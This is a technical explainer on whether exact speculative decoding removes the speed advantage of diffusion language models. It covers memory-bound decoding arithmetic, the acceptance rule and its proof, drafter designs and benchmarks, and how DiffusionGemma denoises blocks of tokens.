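# Does lossless speculative decoding remove the speed incentive to adopt diffusion language models?

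## Why generating text is slow, and two ways to speed it up

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. It handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Most models in use are *autoregressive*, meaning they write one token at a time and base each new token on all the earlier ones. Speculative decoding and diffusion both use the same spare hardware capacity to generate tokens faster. Speculative decoding keeps the autoregressive model and has it check several guessed tokens at once. A diffusion language model instead starts with noise or blanks and refines a whole block of tokens over several passes.

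### One token per pass

A *forward pass* is one run of the network over its input. The chip multiplies the input by the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The server draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In symbols, the model gives a text of L tokens the probability

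p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

and the server works through the product from left to right. A 500-token answer takes 500 passes. They cannot run side by side, because pass 200 needs the token that pass 199 produced.

Servers store the intermediate results for past tokens in a *KV cache* (for "keys and values") to avoid recomputing them. Each pass then computes results only for the newest token and reads the rest from the cache. Reading a prompt is much faster per token than writing an answer, because all of the prompt's tokens are known in advance and one pass can process them together.

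### Why one user leaves the chip idle

The weights are stored in memory next to the chip's arithmetic units, and the chip has to move them to those units before it can multiply by them. A pass therefore takes at least as long as the slower of moving the data and doing the arithmetic. The work is *memory-bound* if moving the data takes longer and *compute-bound* if the arithmetic does.

As an example, a dense model, which uses every weight for every token, might have 70 billion weights stored at one byte each and run on an H100. NVIDIA, which makes the H100, lists 80 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and a peak 8-bit rate of 3,958 trillion operations per second. That peak rate assumes a special pattern of zeros in the weights. For ordinary weights, the rate is half that, or 1,979 trillion. NVIDIA (2022) gave both rates when it announced the chip, rounded to roughly 2,000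 and 4,000 trillion.

Each token needs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. So, for one token:

- reading the weights takes 70 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second = 20.9 milliseconds;
- the arithmetic takes 140 × 10⁹ operations ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second = 0.07 milliseconds.

The user gets at most 48 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), writing one token at a time is memory-bound on all practical hardware, because it does only about two operations per byte of weights read. An H100 could do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

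Now put more tokens into the same pass. The chip still reads the weights once, while the arithmetic grows by 0.07 milliseconds per token. The two times meet at 20.9 ÷ 0.07, or about 295 tokens. This is the *saturation point*: below it extra tokens are nearly free, and above it each one costs time. The size of the model cancels out, which leaves

saturation point = (operations per second × bytes per weight) ÷ (2 × bandwidth).

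Finn's *How fast can an LLM go?* also gets 295. Jacob Austin and colleagues get 298 for the H100 at 16-bit precision in *All About Rooflines*, from How To Scale Your Model (2025). The precision hardly matters, since 16-bit weights take twice as long as 8-bit weights both to read and to multiply. But if a server stores weights in 8 bits and multiplies in 16, the figure halves to about 150.

Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, called the underlying hardware ratio "reasonably stable" at around 300 in a 2026 lecture on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. NVIDIA's figures show more change. At 8 bits, the formula gives about 153 tokens for the older A100, 295 for the H100 and 456 for the Rubin chip now in production. Arithmetic capacity has grown faster than memory bandwidth, so serving a single user leaves more of that capacity unused with each generation. *Challenges and Research Directions for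 Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) calls the current design philosophy a mismatch for generating text and recommends better memory and networking instead. Chips built that way would have less idle arithmetic capacity to exploit.

Real systems fall short of the theoretical maximum of 48 tokens per second. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user. With one of these models, an H100 reached only 27% of the speed its bandwidth allows, while the much slower L4 chip reached 81%. Chen attributes the gap to the time the host processor spends launching each small computation. Removing most of that overhead made the H100 1.26 times faster, but each step still took well over twice the theoretical minimum time, so launch overhead can't explain the whole gap. For larger models and many users, Finn found that most benchmarked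 set-ups reached 20–50% of the theoretical limit.

Two features of current models also change this calculation. The first is the KV cache, which the chip has to re-read at every step. At long context, the cache is about as large as the weights or larger, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The second is the *mixture-of-experts* design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks, or experts. For a single token, the chip reads only the active weights. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* put these at about 21 GB per token for the model GLM-5, which gives a ceiling of some 3,000 tokens per second on a server with eight B200 chips. But different tokens go to different experts, so a pass with many tokens reads nearly all the weights but uses only a fraction of them for each token. Pope's rule is to multiply the saturation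 point by the ratio of total to active weights. Google's Gemma 4 26B has 25.2 billion weights and activates 3.8 billion of them per token, which puts its saturation point on an H100 near 1,900 tokens.

### Batching, and two kinds of speed

Servers usually fill the idle arithmetic capacity by collecting requests from many people and advancing all of them by one token in each pass. The number of requests in a pass is the *batch size*. Pope compares batching to a train that leaves about every 20 milliseconds with whoever is on the platform. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, a step takes nearly the same time for one user as for 256.

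Users in a batch share the weights, but each needs a separate KV cache. In the worked example, the weights leave 10 GB of the H100's memory free. At the 164 kilobytes per token that Finn calculates for a 70-billion-weight Llama model, this holds about 61,000 tokens of conversation in total, or roughly 200 tokens for each of 295 users. Operators therefore spread large models over several chips. Larger batches also make every step slower because there is more cache to read.

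Austin and colleagues worked out the consequences for a 13-billion-weight model on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips in *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*. In the version below, every user has about 8,000 tokens of context, and the caches are a fifth the size of the original model's. The step times and totals are the theoretical limits they calculated, and the per-user speeds are calculated from the step times.

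| Batch size | Time per step | Per-user speed | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 ms | 240 tokens/s | 240 tokens/s |
| 8 | 5.6 ms | 179 tokens/s | 1,429 tokens/s |
| 64 | 17.0 ms | 59 tokens/s | 3,757 tokens/s |
| 240 | 53.0 ms | 19 tokens/s | 4,529 tokens/s |

(The last row is hypothetical, because those eight chips don't have enough memory for 240 such users.)

*Per-user speed*, the rate at which one person's answer arrives, determines how long that person waits. *Total throughput*, the rate at which the whole server produces tokens, determines the cost per token. At Pope's rough figure of $2 per hour to rent a GPU, the H100 in the worked example would produce tokens for one user at about $12 per million. At the saturation point, the cost would be 4 cents per million, ignoring the caches.

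Patel mentions that some providers sell "fast modes" that deliver tokens 2.5 times as quickly for six times the price, which Pope attributes mainly to smaller batches. The demand for this speed is fairly new. According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, ten tokens per second, about human reading speed, was once considered fast enough. That changed when models began to reason at length and work in agentic loops, where users wait for the final result without reading most of the tokens. Spreading the model over more chips speeds up generation only up to a point, because each exchange of data between chips adds a fixed delay.

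### Filling the idle arithmetic for one user

The saturation point is a number of tokens per pass, whether they come from 295 conversations or from one. If a single user's request could put many tokens into each pass, it could use the arithmetic capacity that batching would otherwise give to other users. But the request's next tokens aren't available yet, because an autoregressive model generates them one at a time.

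Speculative decoding gets around this by guessing several tokens ahead. The guesses come from a *drafter* that takes little compute, which may be a small model, an added layer or a lookup rule. The main model then checks them all in one pass, much as it would read a prompt, and an acceptance rule determines how many to keep. The gain is measured in *tokens per forward pass*, meaning finished output tokens divided by the main model's passes. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) puts it at 3 to 6 for a typical draft of eight tokens. In the worked example, eight tokens need only 0.6 milliseconds of arithmetic, which adds no time because it happens during the 20.9 milliseconds of reading. At four tokens per pass, the ceiling rises from 48 tokens per second to about 190, before accounting for the drafter's time. Epoch AI gives a more cautious estimate of up to double the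 speed, at no extra cost per token.

A diffusion model uses each forward pass to revise a whole block of tokens. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind made by retraining Gemma 4 26B, starts from 256 random tokens and corrects them together. Each round of correction is a *denoising step*, and a block takes about 12 on average, so the model generates around 20 tokens per forward pass. The team reports roughly 1,500 tokens per second for one user on a single H100. At the same 20 tokens per pass, a dense 70-billion-weight model would have a ceiling near 960 tokens per second, since 256 tokens is still just under its saturation point of 295. Google describes the change as a move from memory-bound to compute-bound work. That overstates the change for DiffusionGemma with one user, because by the arithmetic above it would take about 1,900 tokens to saturate a mixture-of-experts model of this shape.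 The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* more carefully describes a move "toward" a compute-bound regime.

### What "lossless" means

An acceleration method is *lossless* if it leaves the probability distribution of the main model's output unchanged, so that every possible answer is exactly as likely as before. If the model samples its tokens, it can still answer the same question differently each time, as it could without acceleration. If the server always takes the most probable token, the text must be identical to what the main model would produce without acceleration.

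Speculative decoding can meet this standard because the main model has final control over every token. A poor drafter slows generation but doesn't affect the answer. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, test both forms of the standard and list the exceptions in *Speculative Decoding*. Rounding errors and changes in batch size can shift the probabilities slightly. The developers don't guarantee identical probabilities from run to run even without speculation, so these exceptions are little evidence against speculation in particular.

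Diffusion has no such guarantee, for two reasons. First, retraining changes the network's weights, and the DiffusionGemma team acknowledges that its model performs worse than the original Gemma 4. Second, the model samples the tokens it updates in the same step independently of each other's new values. Suppose the next two words should be "Buenos Aires" or "Hong Kong", with equal probability. An autoregressive model picks the first word and then the one that goes with it. A model that draws both words at once, each from its own probabilities, will write "Buenos Kong" or "Hong Aires" half the time. Later denoising steps can repair such clashes, and DiffusionGemma has a mechanism for this, but these repairs don't guarantee that the output follows the original model's distribution.

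A service operator can adopt speculative decoding by changing the serving software, while diffusion requires deploying a different model and evaluating the quality of its answers again. The DiffusionGemma team's own figures are 20 tokens per pass for diffusion and 3 to 6 for speculative decoding. If lossless speculative decoding captures most of the speedup that users care about, what reason remains to switch to diffusion?

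One view is that no speed incentive remains, because speculative decoding is fast enough, is still improving, and doesn't reduce quality. Another is that diffusion keeps a decisive speed lead, because a drafter's guesses fail more often the further ahead it guesses, while a diffusion model can finish far more tokens per pass. A third is that diffusion will mainly be used inside speculative decoding, as the drafter for an ordinary autoregressive model. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) lists this arrangement as a separate line of work.

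## The case that exact speculative decoding is enough

Because speculative decoding is lossless, the results of a developer's quality and safety tests on the main model still hold. Switching to diffusion would mean running all those tests again. If speculative decoding is fast enough for what users want to do, a developer has little reason to switch.

Google followed this reasoning on its Pixel phones when it froze the weights of Gemini Nano v3 and trained only an added drafting layer. In *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction*, Cohen and Ramanovich (2026) call the result "strictly an efficiency optimization" with no loss of capabilities or safety alignment. In *EAGLE-3*, which introduced one of the most widely used drafters, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) didn't evaluate the quality of the generated text, because they had changed neither the main model's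 weights nor the strict acceptance rule.

*Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) reports that speculative decoding speeds up AI Overviews in Google Search, and *A New Era of Discovery* (Matias, 2026) credits newer versions of it for the speed of Gemini 3.5 Flash. So diffusion models are competing with autoregressive models that are already accelerated, and comparing them with plain one-token-at-a-time generation overstates their speed advantage.

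### The acceptance rule

Two Google teams arrived at the same rule independently: Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and, at DeepMind, Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. Let p(x) be the probability that the main model gives to x as the next token, and q(x) the probability that the drafter gives to it. (The DeepMind paper uses the two letters the other way round.) One round works like this:

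1. The drafter writes k tokens, drawing each from q.
2. The main model reads all k tokens in one forward pass. This gives p at each drafted position and at the position after the last one.
3. From left to right, the server keeps each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, the server draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled so that it sums to 1, and throws away the rest of the draft.
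5. If every drafted token survives, the server draws one more token from p at the position after the last.

A round therefore adds between 1 and k + 1 tokens. Even if the main model rejects every drafted token, it needs no more passes than it would without speculation.

To see why the output follows p, take a single position. A token x can end up there in two ways. The drafter may propose it and the server keep it, which happens with probability

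q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

Adding this up over all tokens gives the total probability of keeping the draft, β = Σ min(p, q), which is the overlap between the two distributions. Otherwise, with probability 1 − β, the server rejects the draft and may pick x as the replacement. The positive part of p − q equals p − min(p, q), and this sums to 1 − β. The replacement step therefore contributes

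(1 − β) · (p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))) / (1 − β) = p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)).

The two contributions add up to p(x), regardless of how good q is. This holds at every position given the text before it, so the whole answer has the same probability as it would under the main model alone. The server has to discard everything after a rejected token because the drafter generated those later tokens to follow it.

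Here is the rule for a vocabulary of two tokens, with p = (0.6, 0.4) and q = (0.8, 0.2):

| Token | p | q | Drafted and kept | Added as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The drafter proposes A too often, so the server rejects a quarter of the As and replaces each with B. Overall, it keeps the draft 80% of the time. A simpler exact method would also draw a token from p and keep the draft only if the two matched, which would happen just 56% of the time here. Leviathan and colleagues give a more extreme example, where both models pick uniformly from the numbers 1 to 100. The acceptance rule keeps every draft because the models are identical, but matching would keep only one in a hundred.

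If the server always takes the most probable token, p is 1 for that token and 0 for the others. The rule then keeps a drafted token exactly when it matches the main model's first choice.

### How many tokens a pass yields

Suppose that the server accepts each drafted token with the same probability a, independently of the others. A round always yields at least one token. It yields at least two if the first draft survives, which has probability a, at least three with probability a², and so on up to k + 1. The expected number of tokens per forward pass is the sum of these probabilities:

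1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a).

With a = 0.7 and k = 3 this gives 2.53, and with a = 0.9 and k = 7 it gives 5.7. The total stays below 1/(1 − a) however long the draft is. That limit is 3.3 for a = 0.7 and 10 for a = 0.9. Past the first few tokens, a more accurate drafter helps much more than a longer draft.

Drafting also takes time. If one pass of the drafter takes a fraction c of the time of a main-model pass, a round lasts as long as 1 + kc main-model passes, and

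speedup = (1 − a^(k+1)) / ((1 − a)(1 + kc)).

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding: Performance or Illusion?*, measured this fraction in vLLM on H100 chips. It was about 0.125 for a 1-billion-weight drafter with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, and an estimated 0.375 for a 0.6-billion-weight drafter with the 8-billion-weight Qwen3. The formula then gives these speedups:

| Acceptance rate and draft length | Free drafter | c = 0.05 | c = 0.125 | c = 0.375 |
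|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.7, k = 3 | 2.53 | 2.20 | 1.84 | 1.19 |
| a = 0.8, k = 5 | 3.69 | 2.95 | 2.27 | 1.28 |
| a = 0.9, k = 7 | 5.70 | 4.22 | 3.04 | 1.57 |

Speculative decoding typically makes generation 2 to 4 times faster for a single user, because real drafters mostly fall in the middle of this table. Leviathan and colleagues found acceptance rates between 0.5 and 0.9 for drafters about a hundred times smaller than the main model. With their best drafter, they measured speedups of 2.3 to 3.4 times for T5-XXL, a translation and summarisation model with 11 billion weights. Chen and colleagues at DeepMind measured speedups of 1.9 to 2.5 times for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights. On two of their three tests, Chinchilla ran faster than the theoretical limit that memory bandwidth sets for generating one token per pass.

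Drafting more tokens at a time soon stops helping. For news summaries, Chen and colleagues found that three drafted tokens were best, since each further one required another drafter pass and was less likely to be accepted. Rejected tokens also waste arithmetic. In the example with a = 0.7 and k = 3, the chip does 1.58 times as many operations per finished token, which adds time unless the chip has spare arithmetic capacity.

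Some published speedups are much higher than 4, partly because they are measured against a slow baseline. Li and colleagues report 4.4 times for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of chat questions, using a research implementation. On the same model and questions, the team behind the serving program SGLang measured 158 tokens per second without speculation and 373 with it on one H100, or 2.4 times. SGLang wastes less time per pass, so the time spent drafting and checking offsets more of the gain. The team may also have used shorter drafts, as it did in its tests with many users. Liu and colleagues measured speedups of only 1.7 to 2 times for a single user in vLLM, using three-token drafts from EAGLE, an earlier drafter of the same family.

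### Better drafters

The first drafters were small models from the same family as the main model. Leviathan and colleagues compared three of them on translation. Acceptance rose with size, from 75% at 77 million weights to 80% at 250 million and 82% at 800 million, but the speedup fell from 3.4 times to 2.8 and then 1.7 because the larger drafters were slower. A drafter's speed also depends on its number of layers. Chen and colleagues' main model, Chinchilla, took 14.1 milliseconds per token, and a conventional 7-billion-weight drafter would have taken 5. They instead trained a wide drafter with 4 billion weights and only eight layers, which took 1.8.

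A separate draft model also takes up memory. In Liu and colleagues' Qwen3 set-up, the draft model's cache raised the memory needed per token of conversation from 144 to 256 kilobytes.

*Text lookup* needs no draft model. The server searches the prompt and the answer so far for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens, then proposes the tokens that followed it. Liu and colleagues found that this took less than 2% of the running time. Lookup was usually the weakest method, but it did very well on code editing, where the answer repeats much of the prompt. When the overlap was high, five-token lookup drafts gave up to twice the speedup of the EAGLE drafters. Lookup also came close to EAGLE-3 on long reasoning (speedups of 1.50 to 1.58 times, against 1.64 to 1.80), probably because a model repeats the same variables and phrases as it works through a problem.

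EAGLE drafts with a small network attached to the main model. A separate drafter uses only the text, whereas EAGLE also uses the main model's *features*, the numbers its top layer computes, which are then converted into token probabilities. EAGLE predicts the next set of features, turns them into a token and repeats. In one test on the 33-billion-weight Vicuna, the survey *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) measured a speedup of 1.45x for lookup and 1.79x for a small draft model. Medusa, which adds several prediction heads to the main model, reached 2.22x, and EAGLE reached 2.81x.

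EAGLE proposes several alternatives for each position, forming a tree with a fixed shape, and the main model checks all the branches in one pass. Its successor, EAGLE-2, improves the tree's shape by extending the branches that the drafter is most confident about and pruning the others.

EAGLE-3 came out of a failed attempt to improve EAGLE with more training data. Li and colleagues traced the failure to the requirement that the drafter reproduce the main model's features, so they dropped that requirement. The first drafted token improved, but the second was accepted far less often, because the drafter now had to continue from its own output and had not been trained on such input. They therefore fed the drafter its own output during training. They also gave it features from low, middle and high layers, since the top layer's features contain mainly what the model needs for the next token. On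 Llama 3.1 8B, dropping the feature requirement raised tokens per forward pass from 4.05 to 5.37, and the mixed features raised them to 6.13. After these changes, more training data also helped.

EAGLE-3 has since moved into commercial use. LMSYS's *From research to production* (2025) describes it on Google's Vertex AI cloud service, where the drafter is 2–5% of the size of the main model and makes generation about two to three times faster. Apple's *Mirror Speculative Decoding* reports an average improvement of 30% over EAGLE-3, with speedups of 2.8 to 5.8 times on models of 14 to 66 billion weights, without weakening the acceptance rule.

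*Multi-token prediction* (MTP) builds the drafter into the model, so users don't have to train or find one. The developer trains one or more extra layers, usually together with the main network, to predict tokens beyond the next one. Google's *Accelerating Gemma 4* describes MTP drafters that share the main model's features and cache and make it generate text up to three times as fast. Developers can also add MTP afterwards, as with Gemini Nano. Its drafter reads the frozen model's cache directly, which saves 130 MB of the phone's memory, and Cohen and Ramanovich report that it correctly predicts nearly two extra tokens per pass.

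With all of these drafters, later positions in the draft contribute less, partly because a token counts only if every token before it was accepted. At a = 0.7, the fourth drafted token is accepted 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of the time, even if the drafter is as accurate there as at the start.

The drafter is usually less accurate at later positions. At the first position it works from features that the main model has computed, but those features don't exist yet for later positions, so it has to use its own output instead. Liu and colleagues measured MTP acceptance of 0.92, 0.68 and 0.38 at the first three positions for GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-weight model. Its published weights include only the MTP layer trained for the first position, and the server reuses that layer for the others. However, in tests by Li and colleagues, EAGLE's acceptance rate fell clearly as it relied more on its own output, while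 EAGLE-3's hardly changed. Training can therefore fix this loss of accuracy, but the acceptance probabilities still multiply across positions.

### Ling-3.0-flash at 1,120 tokens per second

Speedups of 2 to 4 times don't by themselves bring an ordinary model to the 1,000 tokens per second advertised for diffusion models. In August 2026, LMSYS's *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor* reported a system that reached that speed. Engineers from the SGLang team and Ant Group ran Ling-3.0-flash, Ant's mixture-of-experts model, on four of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. They served one request at a time, with 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, and set the model to always choose the most probable token.

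| | MTP, at the start | MTP, after the first fix | MTP, tuned | DSpark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per second | 288 | 526 | 606 | 1,120 |
| Mean time per token | 3.33 ms | 1.76 ms | 1.53 ms | 0.78 ms |
| Tokens per forward pass | 3.14 | 3.13 | 3.25 | 9.95 |

The rise from 288 to 606 tokens per second came almost entirely from shortening each round from about 10.5 to 5 milliseconds. Better guessing contributed almost nothing, since the starting point already used MTP and got 3.14 tokens per pass. One delay arose because the host processor waited for the chips to finish each round before it prepared the next, which added about half a millisecond per round. The engineers removed that wait, let small computations overlap and merged some of them. None of this is specific to speculation, and an operator could apply much of it to plain generation or to a diffusion model.

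They also tried different draft lengths for MTP. Going from three drafting steps to four raised tokens per pass from 3.11 to 3.37 and made generation faster. A fifth step added only 0.08 tokens per pass and slowed generation at that stage of the work, as expected from the formula.

The second jump, from 606 to 1,120, did come from better guessing. The engineers replaced MTP with DSpark, a newer drafter that proposes a whole block of tokens at once, and ran both on the same machine with the same 1,000 requests. DSpark yielded about ten tokens per pass from a 16-token block, which by the formula implies an acceptance rate of roughly 93% per position, against about 75% for MTP. Tokens per pass tripled, but the mean time per token only halved, probably because requests differed widely. The median request took 0.51 milliseconds per token and the mean was 0.78, so a minority must have been much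 slower.

The result is weak evidence about ordinary use because it depends on the text, and the workload was synthetic. Artificial prompts can easily lead a model into repetitive answers, which are easy to guess. For this reason, vLLM's developers used real tasks instead of random token sequences when they compared drafters on AMD chips. LMSYS cautions that the 9.95 figure describes this workload and not the model. The only real task LMSYS reports is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on which the same software produced 511 tokens per second.

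Other users can't reproduce the headline figure with the published drafter either. The engineers measured 9.95 tokens per pass with a version that drafts blocks of 16 tokens, but the version they released drafts blocks of eight, so it can't produce ten tokens in a pass. Earlier DSpark runs with the same input and output lengths gave only 4.5 to 4.7 tokens per pass and at best 1.34 milliseconds per token. If those runs used eight-token blocks, doubling the block size at the same accuracy would have raised 4.7 only to about 5.4, so the drafter must also have been better trained or the text more predictable.

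The results include no run without speculation, so they don't show how much speculation contributed, but the timings do set an upper limit. A tuned MTP round took about 5 milliseconds, including drafting, and a plain pass would take no longer. Plain generation would therefore reach at least about 200 tokens per second, so DSpark's speedup over plain generation is at most six times.

The experiment shows that an autoregressive model can deliver more than 1,000 tokens per second to one user under the strict acceptance rule. LMSYS mentions that Xiaomi also announced 1,000 tokens per second in June 2026, for a model with a trillion weights. But on ordinary text the Ling figures support about half that speed, on four chips newer than the single H100 on which DiffusionGemma reached roughly 1,500. Exact speculation is already enough for someone who wants 500 tokens per second and unchanged answers,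 but the evidence that it matches diffusion across everyday tasks is much weaker.

### Where "lossless" stops being true

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but chips round their results. When a model checks several tokens in one pass, the chip can add numbers in a different order than when the model generates them one at a time, which changes the last digits. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then differs too. Chen and colleagues said from the start that their method preserves the distribution only "within hardware numerics" and that they didn't expect identical outputs. Their benchmark scores stayed close, with Chinchilla solving 45.1% of a set of programming problems without speculation and 47.0% with it.

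Liu and colleagues measured the effect in vLLM by comparing average answer lengths when the server always takes the most probable token. For one user, answers averaged 737 tokens without speculation and between 731 and 750 with the different drafters. Changing only the batch size, with no speculation, moved the average between 674 and 737. Turning off speculation therefore wouldn't solve the problem for someone who needs the same text every time, for example to reproduce a bug.

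Cohen and Ramanovich's claim that Gemini Nano's output stays "bit-for-bit identical" is therefore stronger than the general guarantee. It can hold only if the phone rounds the same way when it checks several tokens at once as when it generates one.

Exactness also depends on correct software, which some model designs make harder to write. Most of Ling's attention layers fold each token into a running state instead of keeping a cache entry for every token, so a rejected draft would corrupt everything after it. The engineers had the server save a separate state after each drafted token, then continue from the one for the last accepted token. They compared 256 tokens of output byte by byte after each change to catch mistakes. Checking code this way is far less work than evaluating a new model.

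But one of their speedups, moving two components from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, made generation about 10% faster and changed the model's rounding, so the engineers judged that step by acceptance and task scores instead. The tuned system is therefore exact relative to the 16-bit version of Ling, but only approximately faithful to the model they started with. Operators make such changes with or without speculation. The "lossless" label applies to the drafting and checking, not to other optimisations in the same release.

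Relaxing the acceptance rule is a bigger departure, because it changes the probabilities on purpose. In the version Leviathan and colleagues described in their original paper, the server multiplies q by a factor l below 1 before comparing it with p, so it keeps more drafts. No token can then become more than 1/l times as likely as it should be. For translation with T5-XXL, the speedup rose from 2.5 with the strict rule to 3.1 at l = 0.5 and 5 at l = 0.1. They warned that there is no limit on how much less likely a token can become, so answers may lose variety. The upper limit also loosens as phrases get longer, because it applies to each token separately. At l = 0.5, a ten-token phrase could become up to 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as likely as it should be.

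Researchers are already developing methods with relaxed rules. Li and colleagues left Medusa out of their comparisons for randomly sampled text because it loosens the rule there. *Speculative cascades* (Narasimhan and Menon, 2025) combines speculative decoding with cascades, which hand easier work to a smaller model. Cohen and Ramanovich write that Google is studying looser checks for some uses on phones. *Margins, Not Windows* (2026) calls its method "lossy" in the subtitle, and *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites DIVERSED, a "relaxed" method from a conference that year.

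Interest in looser acceptance rules suggests that some developers don't find exact speculative decoding fast enough. But a developer who uses a looser rule loses the main advantage over diffusion, because the answers no longer follow the tested model's distribution. Someone then has to measure their quality and safety again.

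## The case that diffusion keeps a large speed lead

Developers of diffusion models argue that speculative decoding is already close to its limit. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, a drafter that writes one token at a time is too slow to produce long drafts, while one that proposes a whole block at once becomes less accurate towards the end of the block. The team therefore expects speculative decoding to produce only 3 to 6 tokens per forward pass, compared with about 20 for its own model.

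Reaching 20 tokens per pass would be hard with speculative decoding. Tokens per pass can't exceed 1/(1 − a), where a is the acceptance rate, so a would have to be above 95% at every position. The drafts would also have to be much longer than the usual eight tokens, since even a 32-token draft yields only about 16 tokens per pass at 95% acceptance. But speculative decoding can exceed 6 tokens per pass. DSpark reached almost ten with Ling-3.0-flash, although on synthetic text.

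A diffusion model can keep later tokens in a block even after a bad prediction. If its confidence in the tenth token is low, for example, it can keep the eleventh and return to the tenth in the next pass.

### How DiffusionGemma writes a block

A diffusion model learns to repair damaged text. In training, the software takes a finished block of 256 tokens and picks a noise level t between 0 and 1. It then replaces each token, with probability t, by one drawn at random from the vocabulary of 262,000. The network has to predict the original tokens from the damaged block and the text before it. Training minimises

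loss = −Σ log p(original token at position i | damaged block, earlier text),

which is small when the network gives the original tokens high probability. If t is close to 0, the task is like proofreading. If t is close to 1, almost nothing of the block is left and the network has to write it from the earlier text alone. To generate new text, the server starts at t = 1 and works down.

DiffusionGemma writes an answer as follows:

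1. The model reads the prompt and stores the results in the KV cache. In this pass each token draws only on earlier tokens, as in an autoregressive model.
2. The server fills a block of 256 positions with random tokens.
3. One forward pass gives a probability distribution for every position. Attention now runs both ways, so each position draws on the whole block as well as the cached text. The network also receives a summary of its own predictions from the previous step, which the team calls *self-conditioning*.
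4. The server sharpens the distributions in favour of the likelier tokens and draws a token for each position. It accepts the tokens it is most certain of, up to a fixed limit on their total uncertainty.
5. Every other position gets a new random token, and the server goes back to point 3.
6. The server stops when the average uncertainty is very low and the most probable token at every position is the same as in the previous step. The maximum is 48 steps, but the average is about 12.
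7. The model reads the finished block once more, with one-way attention, and adds the results to the cache. That block can no longer change, and the server starts the next one.

Twelve denoising steps and one caching pass make 13 passes for 256 tokens, or 19.7 tokens per pass.

The server measures uncertainty as *entropy*, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one token has all the probability. It accepts positions from lowest to highest entropy, taking as many as it can while the total entropy of all but the last accepted position stays within 0.1. The table below shows how many positions it would accept if all were equally uncertain and each had only two possible tokens.

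| Probability of the likelier token | Entropy | Positions accepted in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.0079 | 13 |
| 99.99% | 0.0010 | 98 |

So to finish a block in a dozen steps, the model must predict most tokens with confidence well above 99%.

Many other diffusion models start from blanks instead of random tokens. NVIDIA's *dLLM Fine-Tuning* gives the LLaDA family as an example. These models gradually fill in the blanks they are most confident about. DiffusionGemma's random tokens make it easier to correct mistakes, because any token in the current block can still change, including one the server accepted in an earlier step.

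The team illustrates this with an arithmetic problem whose answer is −25. The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 began with −1, worked through the problem and had to correct itself at the end. DiffusionGemma also favoured −1 at first, but it was working on the reasoning at the same time and changed its answer to −15 and then to −25, finishing in five steps. This is one hand-picked example, with both models' separate reasoning mode switched off, so it explains the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it helps.

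### Tokens chosen in the same step

Tokens that the server draws in the same step can clash, as in the "Buenos Kong" example, because it draws each one independently. For m tokens drawn in one step from a block x, the probability of a combination is

q(y₁, …, y_m | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x) · … · p(y_m | x).

Such clashes are common in diffusion models, according to *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference* (2026).

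A better network wouldn't remove this problem. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that even if the distribution at every position were exactly right, the product of those distributions would generally still differ from the true distribution when the tokens depend on each other. *ParallelBench* (2025) gives a lower limit on the error of any model that writes its whole answer in one step. The limit is the sum of the tokens' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. In the example with two equally likely cities, each word has an entropy of 0.69, and so does the pair, because the first word determines the second. The lower limit is therefore 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.69.

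DiffusionGemma's acceptance limit follows from the same calculation. The entropy of a combination is at least the largest entropy of any single token in it, so the error is at most the sum of all the other tokens' entropies. The server keeps that sum within 0.1. It can always accept one uncertain token but not two. A single token can't clash with anything drawn in the same step. In the city example, the server would accept at most one of the words. At the next step, the other word's distribution would depend on the accepted word, and the model could complete "Buenos" with "Aires".

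The limit relies on the model's own probabilities, so it does not prevent errors when the model is confident and wrong. The limit also slows the model on text in which each token depends on the ones just before it. The DiffusionGemma team tested the model on a sequence of 20 binary digits, where each digit depended on the previous two. The model filled in the sequence largely from left to right and took seven steps for 40 tokens, including spaces. It averaged fewer than six tokens per step, but an autoregressive model would have needed 40 passes.

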